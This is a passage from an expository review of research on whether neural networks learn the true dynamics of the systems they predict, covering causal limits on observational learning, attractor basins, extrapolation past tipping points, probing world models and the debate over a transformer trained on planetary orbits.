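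Changing the training objective can also improve the results. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) trained networks to predict several turns ahead instead of one, which improved their performance on the same-state test. A further change to the training helped them handle detours. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reran the taxi experiment with another objective and chose test rides that reduced the chance of mistaking poor long-range planning for a faulty map. If a different objective produces a more coherent model from the same rides, the data contained more structure than one-step prediction extracted.

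### Why observation does not fix what an intervention will do

The arguments so far depend on what particular networks learned, but a theorem about causes sets a limit that applies to any learner. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) follow Judea Pearl in distinguishing three levels of question. The lowest is about what we see, such as how often treated patients recover. The next is about what happens if we act, such as how many patients would recover if we treated everyone. The highest is about what would have happened otherwise, such as whether a patient who was treated and died would have survived without the treatment.

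The causal hierarchy theorem states that answers at one level almost never determine the answers at the level above. "Almost never" means that a causal system drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being one where a lower level determines a higher one. The step from seeing to acting has no exceptions, because for every system there is another that produces the same observations but responds differently to some intervention. More observational data and more computing power do not help, because both systems fit any amount of such data equally well.

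One of their examples needs only two variables, treatment and recovery. In the first mechanism, one fair coin decides whether a patient gets the treatment and another decides whether the patient recovers, so the treatment does nothing. In the second, there are four equally common groups of patients:

| Group (a quarter of patients each) | Treated in the data | Recovers in the data | Recovers if we treat everyone |
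|---|---|---|---|
| Never recovers | Yes | No | No |
| Recovers only if treated | No | No | Yes |
| Always recovers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Always recovers | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under both mechanisms, each of the four combinations of treatment and outcome makes up a quarter of the data, so half of the treated patients recover and so do half of the untreated ones. If we treat everyone, however, half of the patients recover under the first mechanism and three quarters under the second. A network that predicts the observations perfectly could match either mechanism. Under the second, the treatment's benefit doesn't appear in the data because the patients it would help never receive it. This gap in coverage resembles those in the training data of physical models, where recordings from one basin of attraction may not determine the dynamics in another.

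The theorem only rules out answering questions about interventions from observations alone. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that observations can answer these questions when we add assumptions, for instance about which variables can influence which.

### Records of experiments

Many training sets record interventions as well as observations. A log of someone's actions and their results does this even if the learner never acts. If a hospital assigns treatment at random, records from a modest number of patients are enough to distinguish the two mechanisms above. Similarly, a code repository records an intervention on a program if it includes an edit and the test results from before and after.

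Text can also describe experiments and state causes outright. Pearl told Mackenzie (2023), in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, that he had overlooked this, and that the limits of his hierarchy no longer held for models trained on text. He had asked ChatGPT about a prisoner shot by two soldiers who both fire on the same signal. After some prompting, it correctly answered that the prisoner would still have died if one soldier had not fired. Pearl still denied that ChatGPT had a causal model, because he expected it to need the same prompting for an inoculation problem with the same structure. He was judging the systems of 2023, and later ones may transfer such reasoning better than he expected.

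*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) found that learners trained only on passive data can learn strategies for discovering causes and apply them once they are able to act. Explanations in the data helped. The experiments made simplifying assumptions, and according to the paper, training in which the learner acts for itself should still produce more robust strategies. The theorem is therefore a weaker objection for language models than it first appears. It applies more strongly to weather models, whose training records come from observing the atmosphere rather than experimenting on it.

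### What larger models should do on this view

Pearl remains the best-known skeptic about scale. A summary of his interview with Sam Harris, in Making Sense's *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism* (2026), reports his view that more data and computing power cannot by themselves produce the advances in causal reasoning that general intelligence requires. This is compatible with what he conceded in 2023 if he means that larger models will repeat more of the causal knowledge people have written down but still be unable to work out new causes from raw data. That prediction would be wrong if a model trained on text reliably found causal relations that nobody had described to it.

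Nikankin and colleagues predict, more narrowly, that improving models' mathematical ability may require fundamental changes to training or architecture, not just adjustments to finished models. They suspect that networks settle on simple strategies early and then reinforce them. In 2025, Vafa and other researchers extended the argument to physics with a transformer that predicted orbits well but, on their reading, had not learned Newton's law.

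*The Heuristics Hypothesis* proposes that networks consist entirely of heuristics, meaning simple local functions, and that they generalize by combining these in ways that the training data did not contain. If so, larger models could keep improving on unfamiliar problems without switching to a single general rule. The arithmetic results suggest that having more heuristics would not be enough for this, since Llama3-8B failed on problems where many of its heuristics already applied.

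## The view that it depends on built-in assumptions and on what the data cover

On the third view, whether a model has learned the dynamics depends partly on the assumptions about the underlying rule built into it before training, and on which parts of the system's behavior the data cover, so low error on a large dataset does not settle the question. Some assumptions are explicit, such as a list of the mathematical terms the rule may contain. Others come with design choices, such as the network's architecture, its starting parameters or its context length (how much of the past it receives as input). Context length matters in the dispute over orbit-predicting models.

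### Half of a simple system

The system x′ = x − x³ has one variable, x, and is at rest when x is −1, 0 or 1, but any small push away from 0 grows. The system settles at 1 from any positive starting state and at −1 from any negative one, so 1 and −1 are attractors, and their basins are the positive and the negative numbers. No trajectory crosses 0, so a recording that starts above 0 never includes a state from the other basin, however long it runs.

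A flexible model trained only on positive states could learn the correct rule for x ≥ 0 and the rule x′ = x below 0, with no error on the training data. The two pieces join smoothly, with the same value and slope at 0, so assuming a smooth rule would not exclude this model. But starting from x = −0.5, the true system reaches about −1.0 at t = 3, while the model reaches −0.5 × e³, or about −10.

Infinitely many such models exist. The rule below 0 could be x′ = x − ax³ for any positive a, which puts the second attractor at −1/√a. The true system has a = 1. With a = 0.01, the attractor is at −10, and the model fits the positive data equally well.

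Now suppose the learner considers only polynomials of degree three or less, x′ = c₀ + c₁x + c₂x² + c₃x³. Exact rates of change at four different states determine the four coefficients. At 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, the rates are 0.375, 0, −1.875 and −6, and x − x³ is the only such polynomial that matches all four, so the learner also predicts the correct rates for negative x, where it has no data.

Even an identifiable rule can be hard to estimate from noisy data. If each of the four measured rates is off by 0.01, the fitted rate at x = −1 can be off by as much as 1.11, even though the fit matches the measurements. More measurements, or more widely spaced ones, reduce this problem.

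### How to score a missing attractor

Göring and colleagues built a general theory of this situation, treating each basin of attraction as a separate domain. They defined two measures of error to expose a missing attractor.

Their statistical error compares how much time the true system and the model spend in each region of the state space. For each starting state, it measures how far, on average, the points of one distribution would have to move to match the other, then combines these distances over all starting states. The topological error is the share of starting states from which the model's long-run behavior is of the wrong kind. The behavior counts as correct if nearby trajectories converge or separate as they do in the true system, the fastest rate at which they do so is roughly the same, and the attractor is in nearly the same place.

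When starting states are spread evenly between −2 and 2, the model with a = 0.01 is right for the positive half. From the negative half it settles at −10 instead of −1, so its topological error is 0.5. Over a long run its statistical error is 9 for each negative start, or 4.5 on average across all starts. Göring and colleagues prove that when a model misses an attractor, both errors are proportional to the size of that attractor's basin. A test on new data from the training basin would detect neither error.

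They call a problem strictly learnable if every candidate model that reproduces the training basins perfectly also reproduces the other basins. The example above is strictly learnable if the candidates are cubic polynomials, but not if they include every smooth rule.

### When one recording is enough

One of their theorems covers methods that choose from a fixed library of terms. The best known is SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics), which fits the rate of change as a weighted sum of a few library terms, such as 1, x, x² and x³. If the library contains the right terms, a single trajectory from one basin is enough to determine the dynamics in every basin, unless some weighted sum of library terms is zero all along that trajectory. Adding such a sum to the rule would change the rule elsewhere without affecting its fit to the data.

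A frictionless oscillator shows how this happens. Its dynamics are x′ = y and y′ = −x, where x is position and y is velocity. If it starts at x = 1 and y = 0, it stays on the circle x² + y² = 1. A learner with a cubic library could equally well choose

x′ = y + x(1 − x² − y²), y′ = −x + y(1 − x² − y²),

because the brackets are zero everywhere on that circle. If we start the true oscillator at a distance of 2 from the center, it circles at that distance forever. The rival law instead makes it spiral in to a distance of 1.

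Every trajectory of this oscillator has the same defect, so a longer recording does not help. Adding a second recording at a different amplitude helps because the brackets are not zero there. Restricting the library to linear terms also works. Friction would help too, since an oscillation that dies away passes through many amplitudes. Göring and colleagues give a quick test that detects the problem from the data and the library, before anyone relies on the fitted rule.

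Having the right library of candidate terms is the harder condition to meet. Without the cubic term in the library, SINDy produced a rule for one system that was at best correct locally. A very large library is not safe either. Suppose we add |x|³ to the library for x′ = x − x³. On positive data |x|³ equals x³, so x′ = x − |x|³ fits perfectly, but starting from −0.5 it diverges to minus infinity in about 0.8 units of time.

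Polynomial laws are common in physics, chemistry and epidemiology, so this method is useful there. For systems such as the brain or the climate, nobody has a reliable list of terms, and SINDy fails on many recordings of complex real systems. Other kinds of assumption can also determine the law where there are no data. For instance, if we knew that the law was symmetric under swapping x and −x, the positive half of the example would determine the negative half without any library of terms.

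### Flexible models with data from one basin

A second theorem covers learners that make no such assumption and can approximate any smooth rule, as large enough neural networks can. For systems with several attractors, under a mild condition, infinitely many rules fit the basins in the training data perfectly and still have an error above some fixed amount on the other basins. This holds whatever error measure the training minimizes.

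The theorem shows that these wrong rules exist, but training could still avoid them. The compression argument gives a reason to expect this, because x − x³ is shorter to write than a rule with a separate piece for negative numbers. Experiments are needed to determine whether real networks learn the general rule.

Göring and colleagues ran theirs on the Duffing system,

x′ = y, y′ = −0.5y + x − 0.1x³,

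which describes something like a ball rolling with friction between two valleys. It comes to rest at x ≈ 3.16 or x ≈ −3.16, depending on where it starts. They trained three kinds of model on four trajectories from one basin, and repeated the training 50 times for each kind:

- a recurrent network, which computes the next state from the current one;
- a neural ODE, a network that outputs the rate of change;
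- a reservoir computer, a random network in which training adjusts only the output layer.

All three kinds matched the training trajectories but did not generalize properly to the other basin. For the recurrent network, both errors stayed high however much data Göring and colleagues added from the first basin. The same three architectures learned the whole system when trained on data from both basins. SINDy, with the right library, recovered both basins from data on one. The results were similar for a system with two chaotic attractors.

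This is good evidence that flexible networks do not find the general rule by default, but the Duffing models were small, with at most 1,842 trainable parameters, and each learned from a single system. A large model trained on many systems might learn patterns that physical laws tend to share, and these would act as an assumption when the model was applied to a new system. The theorem allows this, provided the patterns fit the new system.

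Benchmarks rarely test for the problem. In a survey of 59 papers on learning dynamics from data, Göring and colleagues counted only three uses of systems with several attractors.

### Why training missed the general rule

Part of the explanation is the networks' starting parameters. Göring and colleagues examined untrained recurrent networks. With the small starting parameters that researchers normally use, every network they sampled had a single resting state. Larger starting parameters produced more attractors but made the networks almost impossible to train.

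These networks are therefore biased toward simple behavior, meaning one attractor, rather than toward short rules. The two differ because a short law such as x′ = x − x³ can have two attractors. The compression argument depends on a bias toward short rules, so evidence of a simplicity bias does not by itself support it.

The training process mattered even more. Göring and colleagues took 20 recurrent networks that had learned both basins of the Duffing system and trained each of them further on data from only one, 20 times over. The error on the omitted basin rose about 20-fold, while the error on the other hardly changed. The further training moved the networks away from a general rule they had already learned, as training did in the description-length experiments that started from perfect solutions. The same happened in a six-variable system related to models of the atmosphere.

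To explain this, they measured how the training error changes around the general solution. With data from both basins, the error curved upward in about 172 parameter directions and was flat in about 182. With data from one basin, it curved upward in only 103 and was flat in 311. Many parameter changes that would damage predictions in the second basin therefore no longer increased the training error, so training did not prevent them. General solutions also lay in narrower minima of the error than solutions for one basin did, and gradient descent tends to find wide ones. They suggest designing training methods that preserve several attractors, but expect that knowledge of the particular system will often still be needed.

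### Rare inputs and absent inputs

The theorems above concern regions with no data at all. If an input is merely rare in training, a simple calculation limits how much worse a model can do when it becomes common. Let p(x) be the density of input x in training and q(x) its density in use. The average error in use is

sum of q(x) × error(x) = sum of [q(x)/p(x)] × p(x) × error(x).

Suppose inputs have distribution p in training and q in use, and let R be the largest value of q(x)/p(x). The average error in use is then at most R times the average error on the training distribution. If R is 50, a model that is wrong on 0.1% of inputs from the training distribution can be wrong on up to 5% of inputs in use.

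The worst case occurs when all the errors fall on the inputs whose share grows most. The taxi network trained on random walks came close to this. By Beckmann and colleagues' figures, the states in which it tended to lose its position were 54 times as common in the map-drawing test as in training. Random data spread the density more evenly across inputs, which limits how much an input's share can grow in a test. This may also partly explain why networks trained on random Othello games or random rides did better on unusual tests than those trained on expert games or shortest routes.

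The guarantee can be weak even when the training data cover some of the relevant states. Suppose one in 1,000 training states of x′ = x − x³ is negative, but half of the states in use are negative. Negative states are then 500 times as common in use as in training, so a model that is wrong on 0.1% of training states could be wrong on half of the states in use. To guarantee an error below 1% in use, the training error would have to be below 0.002%.

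If no training state is negative, p(x) is zero for negative x and the ratio is infinite. The bound then gives no limit, even for a model with zero training error, such as the one that uses x′ = x below 0. Only an assumption about the rule can provide one.

The bound also requires that the correct output for each input stay the same, so it does not cover a change of rules. In long forecasts, a model's outputs become its next inputs, so the input density during use depends partly on the model's errors, and nobody can calculate R in advance.

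### Predicting behavior past a tipping point

Göring and colleagues changed only the system's starting state. In *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026) changed a parameter of the system, aiming to predict what happens beyond a tipping point, where a small change in a parameter replaces one kind of long-run behavior with another, such as rest with oscillation.

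Trede and colleagues started from an existing method that trains one network on recordings of the same system at many parameter values. Most of what the network learns is shared across the recordings, but each parameter value also gets its own number, called a feature, and the network's parameters shift in proportion to it. Earlier work had found that these learned features often track the true physical parameter. To forecast the system at a new parameter value, one fits a curve relating the feature to the parameter, reads off the feature for that value and runs the network with it. This had worked poorly outside the training range, and Trede and colleagues trace the failures to three mismatches between the networks and typical physical systems.

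The first mismatch is that a parameter can affect more parts of the network than of the system being modeled. In the Lorenz-63 system, a simplified model of convection in the air, the parameter ρ multiplies one variable in one of three equations, but the feature that represents ρ in the network can change every connection. Training data do not rule out all of these extra effects, and the error they cause can grow in proportion to the distance from the training range. The remedy is to penalize these effects during training and limit how many independent ones the feature can have.

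The second mismatch is that a single feature has to control both where a system comes to rest and how fast it returns there after a small disturbance. For example, the system x′ = p − x³ rests at the cube root of p and returns at a rate of 3x², where x is the resting value. A simple model meant to imitate it near rest, z′ = −kz + h, rests at h/k and returns at the rate k. If k and h both shift in proportion to one feature, then h = a + bk for some fixed a and b.

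| p | True resting position | True rate of return | Resting position with one feature | Value of h needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 8 | 2 | 12 | 2 | 24 |
| 27 | 3 | 27 | 2.19 | 81 |

The model fits p = 1 and p = 8 exactly, with a = −4 and b = 7/3. At p = 27 it has the right rate of return but rests at 2.19 instead of 3, and its resting position cannot exceed 2.33. Trede and colleagues prove a similar limit for their single-feature networks, whose resting position either levels off or grows only logarithmically as the rate of return grows.

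Their remedy, feature splitting, gives the network two features, one that changes only the parameters that affect rates of return and another that changes only those that shift the resting position. In the example, h can then follow its own curve, 3p, and reach the right value at p = 27. Adding a second feature that can change everything does not have the same effect, because it brings back the unwanted changes.

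The third mismatch affects only networks that predict the next time step directly. For the system x′ = −px, a step of 0.1 multiplies x by e^(−0.1p), which is 0.905 for p = 1 and 0.819 for p = 2. A model whose multiplier varies linearly with a feature that tracks p extends these two values along a straight line. At p = 12 the line gives −0.04 instead of the correct 0.30, so x would change sign at every step. Neural ODEs avoid this because they learn the rate of change.

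Trede and colleagues do not solve this third problem, but they derive a formula for how far such a model can extrapolate. It estimates the leading part of the error from the trained network alone and gives the point where that estimate exceeds a chosen tolerance. In the one-variable example, the estimate is half the square of the multiplier's distance from 1. With a tolerance of 0.05, the range ends at p ≈ 3.6. This limit serves as a warning, but other errors can make the forecast fail earlier.

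### How far the remedies reach

They tested the remedies on two simulated systems, with 10 training runs for each setting. The second, the Selkov system, models chemical oscillations that occur when cells break down sugar.

| | Lorenz-63 | Selkov |
|---|---|---|
| Training range | ρ from 5 to 22.5 | b from 0.8 to 1.1 |
| Behavior in training | Settles at one of two resting states | Settles at a resting state |
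| Test range | ρ from 22.5 to 35 | b from 0.3 to 0.8 |
| New behavior | Chaos | Steady oscillation, then rest again |
| Most effective remedy | Limiting the feature's effects, together with splitting | Feature splitting |

On Lorenz-63, neural ODEs with and without the limits on the feature's effects did about equally well inside the training range, but past the tipping point only those with the limits reproduced the chaotic behavior. A step-by-step network gave a similar result at ρ = 29, where the version without the limits came to rest instead of behaving chaotically. On the Selkov system, models with feature splitting predicted the start of the oscillation and, at lower values of b, the return to rest. None of these models had trained on data from beyond the tipping points.

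Neither remedy was enough for both systems. On Lorenz-63, splitting alone did not prevent failure, and on Selkov, limiting the feature's effects did not consistently help once the features were split. So the choice of assumption matters, and someone working with an unfamiliar system would not know in advance which one to make.

These assumptions are much weaker than assuming a list of the correct terms, but they still require the parameter to enter the equations in a single form, such as p or p² but not both, and it should affect few things directly. Both test systems meet these conditions. A forecast also needs the new parameter value, and the curve fitted to the features must still hold outside the training range.

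The recordings also had to cover the relevant behavior. For the Selkov system, Trede and colleagues used short recordings of the approach to rest, because noiseless recordings of a system already at rest would not show how it got there. For Lorenz-63, they started the training runs from widely scattered states. Their results therefore concern new parameter values and do not show what a model would do in a basin of attraction it had never seen.

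### What the prediction target leaves out

A model can also fail to learn dynamics that the data cover, if they hardly affect what it has to predict. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, studied this with PokeWorld, a simulation in which a robot finger pushes an object. The object's mass, drag and contact stiffness vary between episodes, but it always looks the same. They trained networks on 4,000 episodes to predict a learned summary of future images, and varied which sensor readings the networks received and which they had to predict.

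They then trained linear probes to estimate the hidden quantities from the networks' activations and scored them by R², which is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for estimates no better than always guessing the average. The score for stiffness was −0.01 when a network received the touch readings but did not have to predict them. It was 0.43 when the network had to predict touch from images alone, and 0.50 when touch was both input and target. Tan and colleagues explain that stiffness hardly changes how the object moves, so knowing it barely helps predict future images, but it does change the peak force on the finger, which matters when touch is a target.

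How far ahead a network predicts matters for a similar reason. An object's velocity barely alters the next image but clearly alters the one 16 steps later. In one set of image-only networks, predicting 1, 4 and 16 steps ahead instead of only 1 raised the score for velocity from 0.30 to 0.64.

Recordings from a real robot showed the same pattern. A probe could read the current force from an untrained network with a score of 0.91, because the force was among the network's inputs. After training on visual targets alone, the score fell to −0.16, apparently because the visual predictions did not need the force information. When the training targets also included force and the position of the robot's hand, the score was 0.88.

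The results for drag show that a probe's score is not enough to tell what a network uses. Probes recovered drag poorly from most networks during contact, yet when an object was gliding freely, one network's predicted glide distance decreased with drag by almost exactly the right amount. Another network also received the object's position and velocity and had extra training targets related to the hidden quantities. A probe could recover drag from it almost perfectly on the same glides, but the network predicted that objects with more drag would glide farther.

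The extra targets also did little to improve predictions of a push's effect. They raised the probe's score for mass from 0.10 to 0.48, but the error in the predicted effect went from 0.68 to 0.72, on a scale where 0 is exact and 1 means predicting no effect. In a separate test, Tan and colleagues kept the network fixed and retrained only its final prediction stage. Training this stage to predict the difference between two actions, instead of future states, reduced the error from 0.34 to 0.19. The network's activations already contained enough information for better predictions, but the original training target had not taught the final stage to use it. These networks all had only about five million parameters, and Tan and colleagues note that larger ones may make more of the physics readable without special targets.

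## The dispute over whether an orbit-predicting model learned Newton's law

In Tan and colleagues' robot experiments, probes could read quantities that the networks did not use well. A similar gap underlies a dispute about planetary orbits, which Kepler could describe without Newton's law of gravity. In 2025, researchers trained a transformer that predicted orbits almost perfectly, but they concluded that it had not learned Newton's law. Two groups responded in February 2026. One accepted the finding and attributed it to the network's design. The other argued that the network had encoded the force of gravity until the test erased it.

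### An accurate predictor of orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. The stars had 0.5 to 5 times the sun's mass, and the planets had at most a thousandth of it. The simulation left out the small pulls between planets. The researchers recorded the positions at intervals of a week or six months, which gave 20 billion tokens, and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on them to predict the next position.

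The predictions had an R² above 0.9999 on new solar systems. One step ahead, the network's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the planet's last position. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

Under Newton's law, the force between a planet of mass m₁ and a star of mass m₂ is

F = G m₁m₂/r²,

where r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Kepler's laws, under which each planet moves on an ellipse with the star at one focus, give the same positions for these simulated planets. The simulation even computed the positions by solving Kepler's equation. Accurate predictions therefore cannot show which rule the network had learned, if either, and a preference for short rules would not clearly favor Newton's.

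### Teaching the network something new

Vafa and colleagues looked instead at how the network generalizes from a little new information. Someone who knows mechanics and sees a few values of an unfamiliar quantity will guess that it depends on masses, positions and velocities. A network that has learned mechanics should have the same inductive bias. Their test, the inductive bias probe, retrains the network and does not read its activations. It has five steps:

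1. Write down the state in the supposed world model. For an orbit, this is the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Make many small datasets in which the label of each input depends only on its state.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on each dataset.
4. Ask every copy to label the same new inputs.
5. Check whether inputs with the same state get the same label, and whether inputs with different states tend to get different ones.

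The labels are otherwise arbitrary, so a new input has no single correct label. The test scores the pattern across all the copies instead of their accuracy.

The simplest case is a walker on a line of five positions. It starts at position 1, and each token moves it left or right or leaves it in place. The sequences "right, left" and "stay, stay" both end at position 1, so each fine-tuned copy should give them the same label. "Right, right" ends at position 3, so it should often get a different label.

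Vafa and colleagues ran the test on this lattice and on Othello, with 100 datasets of 100 examples each. They tested transformers and networks that update a running summary of the sequence, such as LSTMs and Mamba-2. In both columns for each task, a score of 1 is perfect and 0 means the labels carry no information about the state.

| Network | Lattice, same state | Lattice, different states | Othello, same state | Othello, different states |
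|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, not trained on moves | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained on moves | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, trained on moves | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2, trained on moves | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The trained networks' top predictions were legal every time on the lattice and more than 99% of the time in Othello. The lattice result means little because staying in place is always legal, so a network could get a perfect score without tracking its position. The taxi-map study found the same weakness in tests of single moves. In Othello, training the transformer on moves barely changed its same-state score and lowered the other score.

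The networks also tended to merge states that allow the same next moves. On the lattice, for example, positions 2, 3 and 4 all allow every move. In Othello, the transformer's score for distinguishing different boards was 0.46 when the boards had the same legal moves and 0.63 when they did not. All five types of network showed this gap on both tasks. A network fine-tuned to output the whole board often made mistakes that did not change the set of legal moves.

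This fits the networks' training, in which only the legal moves affected their error. But the networks may still have represented the board internally. Earlier edits to Othello-GPT's activations showed that it uses an internal representation of the board to choose moves. Vafa and colleagues' results also show that training on moves helped the transformer learn about boards. On a new task, identifying which color had more discs, the transformer already trained on moves reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random parameters. It also did better on two similar tasks.

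The scores also depend on the amount of fine-tuning data. With 10 labelled examples, the Othello transformer scored 0.86 for the same state and 0.36 for different states. With 500, it scored 0.58 and 0.85. The scores therefore describe how a network learns from a particular amount of new data, which is what Vafa and colleagues set out to measure, but they are not a fixed measure of what the network already represents.

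### Five samples and five laws

For orbits, each label was a weighted sum of the quantities in the state. The researchers compared the fine-tuned transformers with a reference learner that received the true state. The transformers often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar states.

The researchers next tested whether the transformer could predict the force. They fine-tuned it on the planets of our solar system, labelling 1% of the points with the correct force vector, and it predicted the force at the other points poorly. They then fine-tuned it on the size of the force in 9,000 simulated systems with one planet each. To describe its predictions, they used symbolic regression, an automated search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers.

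They repeated the search on five samples of the predictions, which they call galaxies, and got five different formulas. One was

F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁),

and another was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not involve distance at all. None resembled Newton's law. As a check, the researchers predicted forces by averaging those of the two most similar true states. The same search on these predictions found Newton's law in all five samples.

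This is good evidence that the fine-tuned network did not predict forces correctly, but weaker evidence that it applied five different laws. Each "galaxy" was a random sample of 1,000 points from the same test set, and one fine-tuned network made all the predictions. When predictions are poor, a search over formulas can fit their errors differently in each sample. If m₁ in the second formula is the planet's mass in solar masses, it is at most 0.001 and the formula is almost constant, so the search may have found no useful pattern there.

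The size of the force is also hard to infer from a planet's orbit, because the force is proportional to the planet's mass, m₁, which hardly affects the orbit. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two labelled points from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. In the solar-system test, they scaled the forces so that the planet's mass made no difference. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses can be inferred from the motions. Symbolic regression still gave a wrong law, F ∝ m₁/eʳ, so the missing mass cannot fully explain the failure to recover Newton's law.

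A smaller experiment tested three language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, without being told that those ten values were forces. Most of their predictions of the force at the remaining positions were poor. The experiment covered only five solar systems, and newer models have since replaced all three.

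### Coordinates as words

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, accepted that the network had not learned Newton's law and asked why, starting with its inputs. The original experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, like a word. Before training, the network represents each bin by a random list of numbers, so it has no information that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. It has to learn from the data how the bins are arranged in space.

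The network only partly learned where the bins lie in space. Liu and colleagues fitted a linear probe to its representations of the bins, and the probe recovered the true coordinates with an R² of about 0.86. A circular orbit became four blurred clouds of points in these representations. Liu and colleagues argue that a network without a reliable map of space cannot compute distances, and so cannot compute the gravitational force.

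This measurement covers only the representations at the network's input. Later layers could compute accurate positions, and the accurate predictions suggest that they did. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the map might also exist in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

They studied the problem further with a simpler task, predicting points on a sine wave. With V bins and D training tokens, the map's error followed

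1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15.

By this formula, ten times as many bins require about 14 times as much data for an equally good map. Fewer bins make a good map easier to learn but also make the positions coarser.

A network given the coordinates as ordinary numbers does not need to learn a map, but in long forecasts its small errors grow until the predicted planet falls into the star or flies away. Liu and colleagues prevented this by adding random noise to the input positions during training, which taught the network to cope with slightly wrong positions. With the best noise level, these networks predicted orbits more accurately than the best binned networks, whatever the amount of data. Without noise, they could do worse than binned networks on large datasets, which may explain why Vafa and colleagues preferred bins.

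### Two positions or a hundred

Even with accurate inputs, Newton's law did not appear until Liu and colleagues shortened the network's context. The reason is easiest to see from how a position changes over a short time step Δt:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line at constant speed. The last term bends the path and contains the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network given only two positions therefore has to compute the effect of the force to predict the next one. A network given 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue along it.

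Linear probes of the two kinds of network gave these approximate R² values:

| Quantity | Context of 2 positions | Context of 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Size and components of the force | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| Lengths of the ellipse's axes, and a vector giving its orientation and elongation | 0.9 | 0.998 |

As the context length grew from 2 to 100, the force became steadily harder to read from the model, and the ellipse became easier to read. Liu and colleagues call the models at these two extremes Newtonian and Keplerian world models, respectively.

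The Keplerian network was better at long forecasts, although its activations gave the force less precisely. Pangu-Weather similarly forecast better with its longer, less faithful time step. A network given two positions of a planet has to infer the velocity from the difference between them. If each position is off by 0.001 and the time step is 0.2, as in the orbit simulations, the velocity can be off by 0.01. In a straight line, that would put the planet 0.1 off course after 50 steps. With a hundred positions, much of this error averages out.

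Liu and colleagues' description of the Keplerian network as effectively memorizing its training distribution seems too harsh, because an ellipse exactly describes any closed orbit around a single star, including orbits absent from the training data. The network would fail when something other than the star acts on the moving body. After a spacecraft fires its engine, for example, its earlier positions lie on the wrong ellipse, but its current position and velocity are still enough to compute the next step from the force. Liu and colleagues speculate that force-based networks would generalize better to such unfamiliar situations.

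Their evidence for a Newtonian network also has limits. They used the same star mass in every simulation, so the force per unit of planet mass depended only on position. In Vafa and colleagues' data, the star's mass varied, and determining it takes at least three positions, because two don't show how strongly the path bends. A context of two positions would therefore not have solved the original problem.

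The probe results also follow partly from how force relates to position. By the equation above, the force is close to a weighted sum of the previous, current and next positions. A linear probe can therefore recover the force's components from any network whose activations contain all three positions, however the network predicts the next one. This does not explain why the probe also recovered the size of the force almost perfectly from the short-context network, because the size is not a weighted sum of positions.

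*Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?* (Guo and Liu, 2026) tests similar changes in a setting where exact prediction is more informative. Each cell on an 8 × 8 grid is black or white, and its next color depends only on its current color and how many of its eight neighbors are black. The networks saw eight frames produced by a rule absent from training and had to predict the next eight without an error in any of the 512 cells. A standard convolutional network, which processes images in small patches, got 96.3% of cells right but predicted only 18.9% of the continuations without error. Adding each cell's previous neighborhood to a small transformer's input raised its share of error-free continuations from 25.8% to 99.9%.

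In this test, the observed frames contained every case of the rule needed to continue the sequence. A network that had learned a slightly wrong rule would usually make a visible mistake, whereas one that only fits ellipses can match Newton's law on every orbit. But a method that works on such grids may not help with continuous motion. In another experiment, Guo and Liu made a network finish each frame before starting the next. This raised its completion rate on the Game of Life, a grid rule, from 42.2% to 99.9% but barely changed the results for simulated billiard balls.

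### Reading the force without retraining

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) objected to testing the model by fine-tuning it. Fine-tuning changes a network's parameters, so a poor result may reflect the fine-tuning rather than what the network had learned before. They repeated the orbit experiment with a transformer of the same size, but kept its parameters fixed instead of fine-tuning it. They then used a linear probe to estimate the force at the next time step from the activations of the transformer's tenth block of layers.

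They trained the probe on ordinary orbits and tested it on 50 datasets with physical parameters, such as the star's mass, outside the training range.

| Method | Average error | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the positions themselves | 65.2% | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the fixed network | 24.5% | 0.91 |
| Small non-linear probe on the fixed network | 22.5% | 0.88 |
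| Fine-tuning only the last layer | 45.3% | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 81.5% | 0.05 |

The fixed network therefore contained information about the force that fine-tuning failed to use. The linear probe did worse in early layers, which may explain why Liu and colleagues found a poor map at the input. For the planets of our solar system, the probe's correlation mostly stayed above 0.85, but it fell to about 0.4 for Venus, and the average error for Uranus was about 70%. After fine-tuning, the correlation for Jupiter was about −0.9.

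Internò and colleagues also found that, after fine-tuning, the activations of the deeper layers no longer resembled those of the original network. Among the most altered units, the strongest correlations with the planet's speed and distance fell by about 0.15, while the correlation with mass stayed the same. They attribute this to their narrow fine-tuning data, in which the star's mass was always 1, whereas the original training data covered a wide range of masses.

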